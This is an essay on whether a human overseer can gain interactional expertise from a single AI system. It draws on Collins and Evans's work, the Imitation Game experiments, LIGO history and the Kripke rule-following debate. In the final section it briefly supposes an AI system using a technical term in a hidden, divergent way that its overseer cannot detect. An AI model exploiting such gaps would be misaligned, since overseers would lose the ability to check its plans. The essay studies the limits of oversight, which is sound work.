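# Can interactional expertise be gained from a single AI, without a community of human practitioners?

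## What is interactional expertise, and how do people normally acquire it?

Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do, and to judge technical claims in it, without being able to do the work. The term comes from the sociology of science, where it described researchers who had spent so long among physicists that they could argue physics with them. It now matters for the oversight of artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI system proposes plans in a field that no human has mastered, and a person has to approve, reject or correct them. With no human specialist to consult, this overseer could ask the AI to teach them the field, hoping to become roughly like a good project manager, who can tell a sound proposal from a bad one without being able to build the machine. Nobody has directly tested whether that can work. Sociologists have studied how people ordinarily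 acquire this expertise, which is through other people.

### Learning to talk physics

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, named interactional expertise and is its best-documented case. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, traces his contact with the field to 1972, when physicists were arguing over whether one of them, Joseph Weber, had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in spacetime that Einstein's theory predicts. Collins interviewed them for his doctorate. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to almost all their conferences and workshops. He could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper, but he talked about gravitational-wave physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner.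 By the late 1990s he could discuss technical matters competently, and in 2000 he got into a heated argument with the director of LIGO, the American detector project.

The physicists had contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building the detector. Collins did not have this ability, but he had picked up their practice language, the way of talking that belongs to a set of practices, including what its speakers know but do not spell out. He learned it through linguistic socialisation, which means long conversation with people who already speak the language. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) makes learning from practitioners part of the definition. It defines an interactional expert as someone who has learned to converse expertly about a skill "through linguistic socialisation among the practitioners".

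A practice language is hard to learn from books because much of it is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have not put, or cannot put, into explicit statements. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) uses Collins's three types of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, for practical or accidental reasons. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as knowing which problems a field considers worth solving, belongs to the group that maintains it, and an individual can acquire it only by immersion in that group. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte think Collins would be more likely to spot a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics than a graduate student who has the textbook techniques but is only partly socialised.

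Collins estimated in 2004 that acquiring interactional expertise takes months or years. *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) summarises the stages described in a 2007 book by Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans. The newcomer begins with interview questions, moves on to discussion and arrives at fluid conversation. Meanwhile, the practitioners become happy to talk about how they work and start to take the newcomer's criticisms seriously. Eventually they want to hear what the newcomer knows, because he or she can tell them what other scientists in the field are thinking and doing. That last stage only makes sense where there are several practitioners who know different things.

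Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that an outsider can learn to understand a field through talk because insiders do the same. No physicist practises all of gravitational-wave physics. Each one learns one or two narrow specialties and understands the others through talk, so a designer of mirror suspensions knows data analysis in much the way that Collins knows it. The outsider lacks only the one or two specialties that each physicist practises. Collins also observed that nobody calculated or ran an experiment at the committee meetings he attended, some of them at the US National Science Foundation. People talked, and at most they reported what calculations and experiments had shown. Peer reviewers and managers of large projects work under the same conditions, and so would someone who had to approve an AI system's plans.

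### One person can skip the practice, a group cannot

This conflicts with a long philosophical tradition on which understanding a practice requires taking part in it. Collins and Evans accept the tradition for groups but deny it for individuals, a position that *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) calls the separation principle. A group's language and practice develop together and neither survives alone, so there would be no tennis language if nobody played tennis. An individual, however, can come to understand the practice fully through the language alone. Understanding here means what a person can show in conversation or under questioning, and does not include physical skills such as serving, which nobody learns by talking.

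Collins first made the argument with a lion. Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins thinks this is because most of the lion's friends and acquaintances have lion-like bodies and interests. Another natural explanation is that the lion's own body gives it a different world. Its knees do not bend as ours do, for instance, so it would have no use for our notion of a chair. On Collins's view, however, a cub that could speak and was brought up among people would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as people do, although it could never comfortably sit on one.

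One human case that seems to fit is Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet by his account she spoke with complete fluency. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had cited her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies, and Collins adopted it as an example of linguistic socialisation. The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Philosophers on Dreyfus's side replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Ribeiro and Lima pointed out that people fed, washed and carried her, so she had plenty of bodily experience to extrapolate from. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) concede most of this but still ask where her understanding of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation. That is a fair question,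 but it rests on a clinical portrait that Sacks wrote for another purpose, and Collins and Evans themselves call him an unreliable source on the point.

A smaller story from the physicists shows more clearly how this works. At TAMA, a detector in Tokyo, an unexplained noise was spoiling the measurements, and many people blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, the LIGO project manager Gary Sanders repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, who talked him out of it by describing the shaken tube. Collins can't remember whether he shook it himself, but Sanders certainly didn't, and he changed his mind about a physical matter based on a description.

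A piece of practical understanding can therefore pass through two or three people in words, but someone at TAMA had to have knocked the tube. The separation principle allows an overseer not to do a field's work, as long as someone else does it. If an AI system is the only speaker of its field's language, a great deal will depend on whether what it says draws on anyone's practice, and whose.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

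Collins and Evans call the strongest form of the separation principle the strong interactional hypothesis. They propose that, given enough of the right conversation, a person with only interactional expertise could in principle become so fluent in a domain's language that no purely linguistic test would distinguish them from a "full-blown contributory expert". Collins's example is a person blind and in a wheelchair from birth who, after long and intensive talk with tennis players, understands tennis as well as someone who has played all their life.

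Collins and Evans describe this as a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, meant to provoke research whether or not it is true, and they admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing. They also explain why it is hard to settle. A defender can always explain a failed test by saying that the person never had the opportunity to reach maximal interactional expertise, while a critic can explain a pass by saying that the person learned partly by watching or handling things, as nearly everyone who learns a field does. A decisive case has to rule out one of these replies, and such cases are rare. Collins and Evans have since conceded that the hypothesis may need restricting to people who lost access to a practice early in life rather than at birth, because some congenital conditions affect how the brain develops in infancy.

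The hypothesis is less reassuring for the overseer than it seems. Even if it is true, it means only that words can be enough when they come from the right kind of conversation, and in every example so far that has been conversation with members of a practising community.

### The Imitation Game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge questions a hidden man and a hidden woman, one of whom pretends to be the other sex. In their version, the Imitation Game, the judge belongs to the group whose expertise is being tested and sends written questions to two hidden respondents. One respondent is a member of that group and answers naturally, while the other comes from a different group and pretends to be a member. The judge compares the two answers to each question before asking the next.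 Typically after six to eight questions, the judge says which respondent is the pretender, how confident he or she is, and why. The researchers can also send the finished dialogue to further judges.

They score a set of games by the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct identifications − wrong identifications) ÷ all judgements, with "don't know" counted among the judgements

The ratio is around 0 if judges only guess and 1 if they catch the pretender every time, so a low ratio means the pretenders were hard to detect.

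The experiments test how well members of two groups can pass as each other. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives, while most sighted people talk very little with blind people. If passing depends on conversation, blind people should pass as sighted far more easily than sighted people pass as blind. Slides by Collins, issued under the name of the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, give the counts. When blind judges had to spot a sighted pretender, they gave 12 more correct answers than wrong ones in 14 judgements, a ratio of 0.86. When sighted judges had to spot a blind pretender, the difference was 7 in 56, or 0.13. (Collins elsewhere prints these ratios as 86% and 13%, which could easily be mistaken for pass rates.) The ratio was 0.33 when colour-blind judges had to spot colour-perceiving pretenders, and 0.05 when the roles were reversed. For perfect pitch, it was 0.73 when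 the pretenders lacked it and 0.00 when they had it. In a comparison of women and men, who talk to each other all the time, the two ratios were 0.10 and 0.16, a gap that chance could explain.

These results don't all carry the same weight, because hiding an ability, as a person with perfect pitch does when pretending to lack it, seems a good deal easier than displaying one. The blind pretenders had to talk convincingly about something they could not do, and Collins and Evans set up that experiment expecting to find where the strong hypothesis failed. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person can judge whether a tennis ball has landed on the line or a millimetre or two beyond it. The blind respondent replied that players are often badly placed because they are not parallel with the line, and that a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre out. Of four further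 judges who commented on this dialogue, two thought the blind man had given himself away. The other two thought he was the sighted one, because he knew about Hawk-Eye, the electronic line-calling system, or because the other respondent was vague about it.

The participants had become registered blind in their early years but had not been blind from birth. The researchers told the judges to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans concede that the experiment is imperfect but think it comes close to a case of expertise gained through language alone, which Ribeiro and Lima say does not exist.

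A low ratio can also come from a weak judge. Ribeiro and Lima argued that the game measures the questioner as much as the pretender, since sighted people seldom think about what sight involves and may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans now agree that all three players affect the outcome, but say a pretender must still produce plausible answers. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) note in *The Modified Imitation Game* that some people in the original experiment with the blind played more than one role, while the analysis treated every result as independent. Their version removes the judge's questions. Blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group, and new judges rated each description separately. Arsal and colleagues again found evidence that people acquire this kind of tacit knowledge by immersion in the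 group that has it, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to poor questioning.

### Collins takes his own test

Tests of whole groups say little about any one person. Collins has put himself through two.

In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them by email. One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to radiation from all over the sky. Another was whether a radio wave could affect an interferometer with electrically charged mirrors in the same way as a gravitational wave. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The formula above gives (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22, slightly better than perfect disguise. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a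 news agency report, opened with a social scientist who had "fooled" a panel, but added that Collins saw the result as proof of real understanding. The organisers had helped him, though, by banning mathematical questions and editing the dialogues to remove giveaways of style, and nobody asked about personal history, such as who a respondent's doctoral supervisor was. All nine judges also read the same two sets of answers, so the result depends on how one physicist happened to reply that day.

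In 2015 Collins tried again, partly to find out whether his knowledge had faded. Nine people answered eight new questions. This time the markers scored the answers instead of guessing who was who. They did not know who had written each answer, and gave it between 1 point ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum of 32. Collins also marked the whole set, including his own answers.

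| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

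The specialists rated Collins two points below their own colleagues and six points above scientists who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. Having a physics degree and working near the specialists is evidently not enough to acquire the practice language. The numbers are tiny and Collins designed the test he took, so a difference of two points either way means little, but the six-point gap is harder to dismiss.

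The two columns on the right matter most for an overseer, whose job is to mark answers. The social scientists with no connection to the field gave everybody about the same score and could not tell a specialist from an outsider. Collins separated the physicists from the outsiders even more sharply than the physicists did, and he argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as producing one. But he also gave himself the top score. He was marking four months after the event and recognised only two of his own answers, so vanity explains little of this; he agreed with what he had written. He then checked the low marks he had given the physicists by making inquiries in the field, where many people could correct him, and found that he had marked down two answers because he had not understood them.

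### Who counts as an interactional expert?

Collins and Evans deny that passing the Imitation Game is the definition of interactional expertise, as several critics had assumed because the test is so closely tied to the concept. They point out that most of their results compare the success of groups, so they don't show whether a given individual has the expertise, and that a real game may be impossibly hard for someone with less than a decade to spend on fieldwork. For anyone who cannot take the test, they suggest rougher checks. Could you pass an idealised game restricted to technical substance, and if not, which questions would make you fail? How long have you spent in conversation with the core group of specialists? Do you know, without anyone explaining it, which publications those specialists find credible?

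Plaisance and Kennedy think the emphasis on passing has spoiled a useful idea. They prefer Collins and Evans's looser 2002 wording, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with the participants and carry out a sociological analysis. They value such people for the perspectives they bring, and think a test that rewards sounding like everybody else will screen those perspectives out. Plaisance's research group at the University of Waterloo goes further in CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, arguing that failing to sound like a traditional expert can help produce more objective knowledge. Ten years earlier, Selinger and Mix had made the opposite complaint in *On interactional expertise* (2004), that Collins had made the category too wide by treating activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as epistemic equals.

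Collins and Evans answer Plaisance and Kennedy with the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they believed it had caused their children's autism. These parents had a strong and engaging view, and nobody had a bigger stake. Many also felt sure they understood the science. But they had spent no time in the technical conversation of vaccine researchers and could not tell a credible paper from a crank one, so Collins and Evans hold that they had nothing to add on the technical question of whether the vaccine causes autism. A diluted notion, "interactional expertise lite", would have counted them as interactional experts. Plaisance and Kennedy do say that interactional experts must know the key concepts and speak the language. Collins and Evans reply that Plaisance and Kennedy offer no way to check this, and that people who lack the expertise commonly believe they have it.

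The strict reading is the right one for oversight. Plaisance and Kennedy ask who deserves to join discussions among scientists, where someone with a fresh perspective can be worth including even if they are often wrong, because others will catch the errors. But an overseer's approval may be the last check before a plan goes ahead. Someone who has had many interesting conversations with an AI system and feels at home in its subject easily meets the 2002 wording, yet might be no better placed to judge than the MMR parents.

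In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds inconsistencies and needless vagueness in Collins and Evans's work. According to Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, he separates the ability to pass an Imitation Game, which he calls imitational expertise, from the ability to speak a community's language relatively well. He also observes that students learn much of a field from textbooks, exercises and teaching assistants, with little contact with leading researchers, and he sees no reason in principle why people could not gain basic interactional expertise from written sources alone. That would be encouraging for the overseer, since an AI system can supply any amount of text and answer questions about it.

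Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept that a basic competence of this sort exists and can be useful. They say a lone learner can gain relational tacit knowledge by working through problems and could, in theory, gain somatic tacit knowledge from enough exposure to skilled performance. But they don't think a lone learner can gain collective tacit knowledge, and without it a learner is much more likely to misjudge which papers matter and which are out of date. They insist that immersion is part of what interactional expertise means.

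Taken literally, this definition settles the AI case by stipulation. If interactional expertise requires immersion among practitioners, and the AI's field has none, then no overseer can have it, however well they judge the AI's plans. But an overseer needs the competence, whatever we call it, and whether it can be acquired another way depends on what immersion does for a learner.

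## What does a community of practitioners give a learner that one expert might not?

In 2000, Collins had a heated argument with LIGO's director, Barry Barish, about whether Barish knew enough about noise to build the full-sized detectors. Barish was a particle physicist who had taken over the project six years earlier. The argument shows in unusual detail what immersion had done for Collins. Collins and Evans print part of the transcript, with the comments Collins wrote for his readers.

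### The argument about noise

A LIGO detector sends laser light down two long arms at right angles and compares their lengths when the light returns. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths by a tiny proportion, which physicists call the strain:

strain = change in arm length ÷ arm length

LIGO's arms are 4 kilometres long and those of the Caltech prototype were 40 metres, so the same gravitational wave changes the length of LIGO's arms a hundred times as much. Noise is anything else that makes the output fluctuate, and the prototype's noise was already equivalent to a movement of only about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Barish argued that LIGO didn't need to be any quieter than this, because its longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity, which he called a matter of engineering. He allowed that there might be a factor of two he couldn't account for, but not a factor of 20.

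Collins stopped the transcript at this point and asked his readers to work out what he should say next. Barish seemed to have won the argument, because if LIGO only had to copy the prototype at a larger scale, the prototype team had nothing important left to find out. Collins told his readers that if they couldn't think of a good reply, they had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they felt they had followed the physics.

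He asked Barish whether the prototype had used power recycling, in which an extra mirror sends returning light back into the arms. In LIGO this raises the effective laser power about 40 times, according to *Searching for gravitational waves emitted by binaries with spinning components* (2010), and so reduces shot noise, the random error that comes from counting photons. Barish said the prototype had not used it. When asked why LIGO needed it if only the length was different, he explained that the longer arms needed more light. Barish answered "Of course" when asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration, so LIGO might suffer from noise that the prototype's measurements could not have revealed.

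Barish fell back on a distinction between fundamental and technical noise. *Review of the Advanced LIGO gravitational wave observatories* (2022) describes fundamental noise as intrinsic to a detector's design, like the thermal noise in its optics, and technical noise as not intrinsic but still able to limit performance. Barish agreed that power recycling might bring technical noise. He thought dealing with such noise was boring and hard work, and added that the prototype team hadn't been very good at it.

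Collins drew his case partly from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who had been in Caltech's gravitational-wave group in its early days, according to the university's *Interview with Stanley E. Whitcomb*. Spero wanted more fundamental research on noise before anyone built the big machines. Later in the argument, Collins also cited Robbie Vogt, the director before Barish, who had claimed that unexpected noise appeared whenever anyone changed the interferometer's configuration. Barish sincerely believed that only length was missing, and someone who had learned the subject from him alone would have been told so.

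Yet Barish supplied nearly every fact in this exchange and answered each question honestly. Spero gave Collins a reason to ask. An expert can know everything a learner needs to find the weak point in the expert's case but never lead the learner to it, having stopped worrying about it long ago. Collins wrote afterwards that scientists "have already discounted their uncertainties", perhaps without putting them into words. A learner with one teacher therefore gets that teacher's view with the uncertainties already discounted.

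Barish turned out to be mostly right. Stanley Whitcomb, another early member of the project, also told Caltech that the prototype had reached the sensitivity the big detectors would need. LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005, though *The Gravitational Wave International Committee Roadmap* (2011) notes that its scientists had first spent five years improving the instruments by several orders of magnitude. In *LIGO* (2007), the project's scientists could explain the noise very well above 150 hertz and, between 40 and 100 hertz, to within a factor of two, the margin Barish had allowed. But *The path to the enhanced and advanced LIGO gravitational-wave detectors* (2009) lists noise from the system that controlled the arm lengths and from the magnets that moved the mirrors among the things that limited the finished machines, and neither is a fundamental source of noise. Barish was right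 to build, but Spero's worry was still worth knowing about because it showed where the hard work would be.

Collins did not think he should have had a vote because, he wrote, nothing depended on his opinion, whereas Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it. He imagined one exception. If gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer, the uncertainties that the physicists had discounted would matter to the public, and someone who understood the field well enough to point them out might deserve more influence. A person appointed to oversee an AI system holds the position that Collins imagined.

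### Eight reasons for ignoring a paper

Members of a community also learn which papers they can safely ignore. In work from 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper attacked the standard detector design, in which the light travels through a vacuum. One respondent praised its text, equations and figures and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it.

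*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) tabulates eight reasons. The physicists gave seven of them, and Collins supplied the one about training from his general understanding of how science works. The right-hand column below covers how much of each a learner could get from one teacher.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | What one teacher could pass on |
|---|---|
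| Training has directed the reader's attention elsewhere | The assumptions, such as the need for a vacuum, but not the years of training |
| Tacit aspects of style | Some of it, by going through many examples |
| The reader has never heard of the journal | The journals the teacher knows |
| The reader has never heard of the author | The names the teacher knows |
| The reader has never come across this article, or a similar one by the author | The teacher's memory of the literature |
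| The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Most of it, since anyone can look up a record |
| The journal and paper are incestuous in their authors and citations | The pattern, but no clear cut-off |
| It is a typical cranky attack on relativity, a dispute past its sell-by date | The verdict and the history behind it |

Three of these reasons amount to "I've never heard of it". That is good evidence from a physicist who has attended the field's conferences for twenty years, but no evidence from a newcomer, who has heard of almost nothing. A teacher can tell a pupil that they haven't heard of something, but how far the pupil can rely on this depends on how widely the teacher listens.

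Citation patterns are harder to teach than they look. A learner could count how often authors cite themselves and one another, but Collins and Thorne point out that nobody knows where to set the limit. Their own paper cites Collins so often that it might fail such a test, and they hope readers will take it seriously anyway.

A fixed list of trusted and untrusted names would not be enough either, because physicists responded differently to two claims by the same man, Joseph Weber. He had earned their respect, so they considered his claim that his type of detector, a resonant metal bar, was orders of magnitude more sensitive than people had believed. But they ignored his 1996 paper linking his early sightings of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. An outsider who found both claims in a library could not have told from Weber's name how physicists would treat either one.

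The physicists also knew that ignoring papers is risky. One mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein, and another said the author might in principle have had a grand insight, though it seemed unlikely. Collins and Thorne think nearly all the physicists' criteria for ignoring a paper are tacit and that people learn them mainly by talking in small groups of experts. They allow that a language model might learn similar criteria from text alone, but they doubt physicists would be comfortable with this, since a statistical measure of what the field takes seriously would also rule out every radical new idea. Even Collins, after 45 years of contact with the field, had not served the apprenticeship in general physics that its members had served before they specialised.

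A patient teacher could still teach a pupil a lot by going through a few hundred papers and giving a verdict on each. But the pupil could not tell what the field ignores from what this teacher happens to dislike. Asking a second physicist would often reveal the difference within an afternoon.

### Does the language decay without practitioners?

Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is parasitic. They think a practice language spoken by someone who does not practise would atrophy or become distorted unless it was continually refreshed by talking with practitioners. This fits the separation principle, since an outsider can only borrow the language from people who are using it. But they say the idea "needs testing philosophically and practically". Goddiksen disputes it, though Collins and Evans find the objection unconvincing.

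The little evidence on whether expertise decays without contact with practitioners is mixed. When Collins took his second test in 2015, he had been going to about one meeting a year for several years and felt that he had fallen behind on the detailed workings of the instruments. The specialists still rated him close to their own colleagues, so any decay had been slow, at least on the questions they asked. In a much worse case, Collins and Evans blame the outdated expertise of two people who had once been real experts, the virologist Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, for their part in President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant South African women. Neither case tests whether losing contact causes decay, because Collins never lost contact altogether, and expertise can go out of date when the field moves on, even if the expert has forgotten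 nothing.

The two halves of the claim also call for different remedies. Any fluent partner can keep a learner from forgetting a language. Distortion is more troublesome, because a partner who has drifted in the same direction will not notice it. On Collins and Evans's account, contact with people who do the work should prevent distortion, and the claim sets no minimum number. One practitioner might be enough, provided that they keep practising and their conversations with the learner reflect that practice.

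An example from early laser building suggests why this proviso matters. Scientists were trying to build a gas laser called the TEA laser, which works only if the lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode is short. Collins and Thorne recall that scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy its arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. They could succeed without anyone understanding why. Laser builders in general came to explain the difference only later, by the lead's inductance, which is its resistance to rapid changes in current.

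A single expert from the successful laboratory, describing the laser over the telephone, might well have left out the frame, with no reason to think it important until somebody else's laser failed. In a 1998 interview with Caltech, Barish recalled a similar case from his days at a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, where one "magic operator" could tune the beam better than anyone. The operator knew that when he turned one knob he also had to adjust another, but he couldn't quite write it down, so the other operators didn't do it.

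### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

A teacher may also leave out an assumption because it seems too obvious to mention. Longino argues in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that all scientific reasoning depends on such assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones regulate such processes rather than being by-products of them. Scientists usually take an assumption like this for granted, and criticism from people with other points of view makes it explicit.

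The philosopher of science Helen Longino thinks conversation must provide "genuine and mutual checks" rather than "preserve and distribute one subjectivity over all others" (*Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, 1996). She sets four conditions. First, a community must have recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. Second, there must be uptake, which means that the community doesn't just tolerate dissenters but changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism. Third, critics and their targets need shared public standards, so that objections are relevant to the community's aims, and these standards must themselves be open to criticism. Fourth, there must be equality of intellectual authority, so that consensus comes from argument and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. Longino later called this tempered equality, because it does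 not give everyone the same authority on every subject regardless of training.

Private lessons from one expert could meet some of these conditions. A good teacher invites objections and sometimes changes their mind in response. Even tempered equality is hard to achieve, though, because the pupil has learned both the subject and the standards for arguing about it from the teacher. An objection the teacher considers irrelevant will probably seem irrelevant to the pupil too.

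Having more practitioners around doesn't solve this by itself. In the Caltech interview, Barish said that the university asked him to take over LIGO in early 1994, and he gave himself a month to decide. People handed him a proposal from 1989, but nearly everything else was in private filing cabinets. Vogt, who had just lost the directorship, spent a huge amount of time with him, but Barish felt that he was getting lectures without content. He had meant to accept only if he could see that the project would work. He accepted because he couldn't prove to himself that it wouldn't, which he recognised was rather different. An overseer with one uninformative teacher could easily end up approving a plan just because they couldn't prove it would fail.

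According to Barish, LIGO had no internal debate in those years, and information neither came in nor went out. Its design had not changed since 1989, and it still used argon-ion gas lasers when every other gravitational-wave project had moved to solid-state ones. Barish had never worked in the field, but he saw the problem right away. Correcting it was expensive because the mirror coatings suited one particular frequency of light, so new lasers required new optics. Barish was the new director describing the regime of his predecessor, Vogt, who would presumably have told it differently. Still, a learner at LIGO in 1993 would have been surrounded by practitioners and heard very little open disagreement.

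Longino recognises a version of this limit. A healthy community can filter out one member's peculiar assumptions, but nobody criticises an assumption that everybody shares, and it may even look stronger for having survived so much debate. She recommends contact with other communities, which is roughly how LIGO's lasers came to look out of date.

In *What counts as relevant criticism?*, Lari (2024) finds a tension in Longino's account. Longino wants a community's goals to be open to criticism, but she also says that a community need only answer criticism that bears on its goals. Feminist economists who object that mainstream economics asks the wrong questions therefore both do and don't deserve a reply. Lari resolves this by separating arguments within a science from arguments about it, and letting critics in arguments about a science appeal to the wider aims of science. A learner who has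 heard only a field's own standards, from one person, will find it difficult even to begin an argument about the field.

### What the community supplies

These cases suggest five things that a learner gets from a community, and some of them depend on numbers much more than others:

- **Contact with practice** only usually comes from several people. One person who does the work can provide it, as long as that person keeps doing it. Several practitioners make it more likely that someone will notice which details matter, as the laser builders eventually did with the lead.

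- **Visible disagreement** requires several people somewhere, though they need not all talk to the learner. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, describe "ambassadors" who immerse themselves in another group's talk until they can represent its thinking to their own. A teacher like that could have put Spero's case well. Someone must first have held the view in earnest, however, and a learner who hears it at second hand cannot press the dissenter with further questions.

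- **Mutual correction** requires at least two people who can each find the other wrong. A teacher who corrects a pupil is only half of this, because the teacher's own mistakes pass straight through. Collins caught his own marking errors by asking around in the field. Whether a pair can correct each other, with nobody else to appeal to, is a harder question.

- **Knowledge of what to ignore** requires a community to exist, but one well-connected member can report much of it. It is largely knowledge about people: which journals they read, whom they respect and which disputes they consider finished. If a field had only one speaker, there would be no such facts to learn, and the learner would need some other basis for setting a claim aside.

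- **Judges of fluency** must be several if they are to judge fluency in the field's language. One teacher cannot be both the judge and the genuine member in an Imitation Game. A lone teacher can certainly examine a pupil, but a pass then shows only that the pupil talks as the teacher does.

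## Can a shared language rest on only two speakers?

An overseer who learned a field from one AI system, and had nobody else to discuss it with, would belong to a language community of two. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether two speakers are enough for a shared language, mostly without machines in mind. They disagree about what makes it possible for a speaker to use a word wrongly. This problem is practical for an overseer, because someone has to be able to notice if the AI misuses a technical term.

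### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). People can break a rule while certain they are following it, so following a rule must differ from seeming to follow it. Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" whenever it comes back. The diarist can judge whether "S" is the right word today only by the impression that the sensation is the same as before. Whatever seems right to the diarist will therefore be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. He compared checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true.

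Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of a strange operation that Kripke called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The operations plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. A sceptic asks how you know that you have always meant plus by "+", when every sum you have ever done fits quus just as well.

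Defining addition as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together doesn't answer the sceptic, who can ask what you meant by "count", since you have only ever counted a finite number of heaps. Pointing to your habits doesn't help either. *Rule Following*, an encyclopedia article, explains that changing a habit isn't intrinsically wrong, but applying a word against its meaning is. A flash of understanding can't settle the matter either, because no single experience contains the answers to every possible sum.

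The quus puzzle is harder to dismiss when a machine is teaching a new word than it is for "plus", which nobody uses to mean quus. Suppose an AI system teaches an overseer to recognise "brittle" schedules for running a power grid by labelling 56 examples, until the overseer gives the same labels as the AI. The 57th schedule looks brittle to the overseer, but the AI labels it sound. The overseer may have misunderstood the word, the AI may have made a mistake, or the AI may have been using the word for something else that matched the overseer's idea in the first 56 cases. The overseer can't tell from the labels which of these is true. A newcomer to gravitational-wave physics with this problem would ask another physicist.

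### Does a rule need a community?

Kripke's solution was to stop looking for a fact about the speaker alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of a woman who uses the word "green". We can judge that she means green by it if we observe that she uses the word as we do. A speaker can then be wrong, because her use can differ from everybody else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presented all this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and did not endorse it himself.

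The sociologist David Bloor embraced the idea, arguing in *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997) that a rule is a social institution, much like money. On his view, an application of a rule is correct because people collectively treat it as correct, just as a banknote has value because people treat it as valuable.

Two people who disagree about a sum are each out of step with the other, but neither is in a majority. In a class of thirty, a child who answers 5 when the rest agree on another number is the odd one out, whereas in a pair it could be either person. If the pair settles every disagreement by following the same member, that member can never be out of step with the pair. On the community view, an AI system with one obedient pupil would be in the same position as Wittgenstein's diarist, because whatever it called brittle would count as brittle.

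Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker rejected this reading in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They held that no community is needed to connect a rule to its applications, because understanding "add 2" includes knowing that 1,002 comes after 1,000. Someone who writes 1,004 has broken the rule, however many people approve. In their view, following a rule requires a practice, which means doing the same kind of thing regularly and being able to correct oneself. But one person could have such a practice on a desert island, provided that other people could in principle learn it. Kloeg (2013), in *Community Rules*, also resists Kripke's conclusion that an individual alone cannot follow rules, and thinks the lessons of the private-language argument can be kept without it.

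Baker and Hacker seem to be right that a sum isn't made correct by how many people agree on it. Their view is also more encouraging for the overseer. An AI system might use "brittle" in a perfectly regular way, with nobody else using the word, and teach a person to use it too. That person could eventually learn to catch the AI's mistakes, just as schoolchildren defer to their teacher about addition for years while learning a technique that will let them catch the teacher's.

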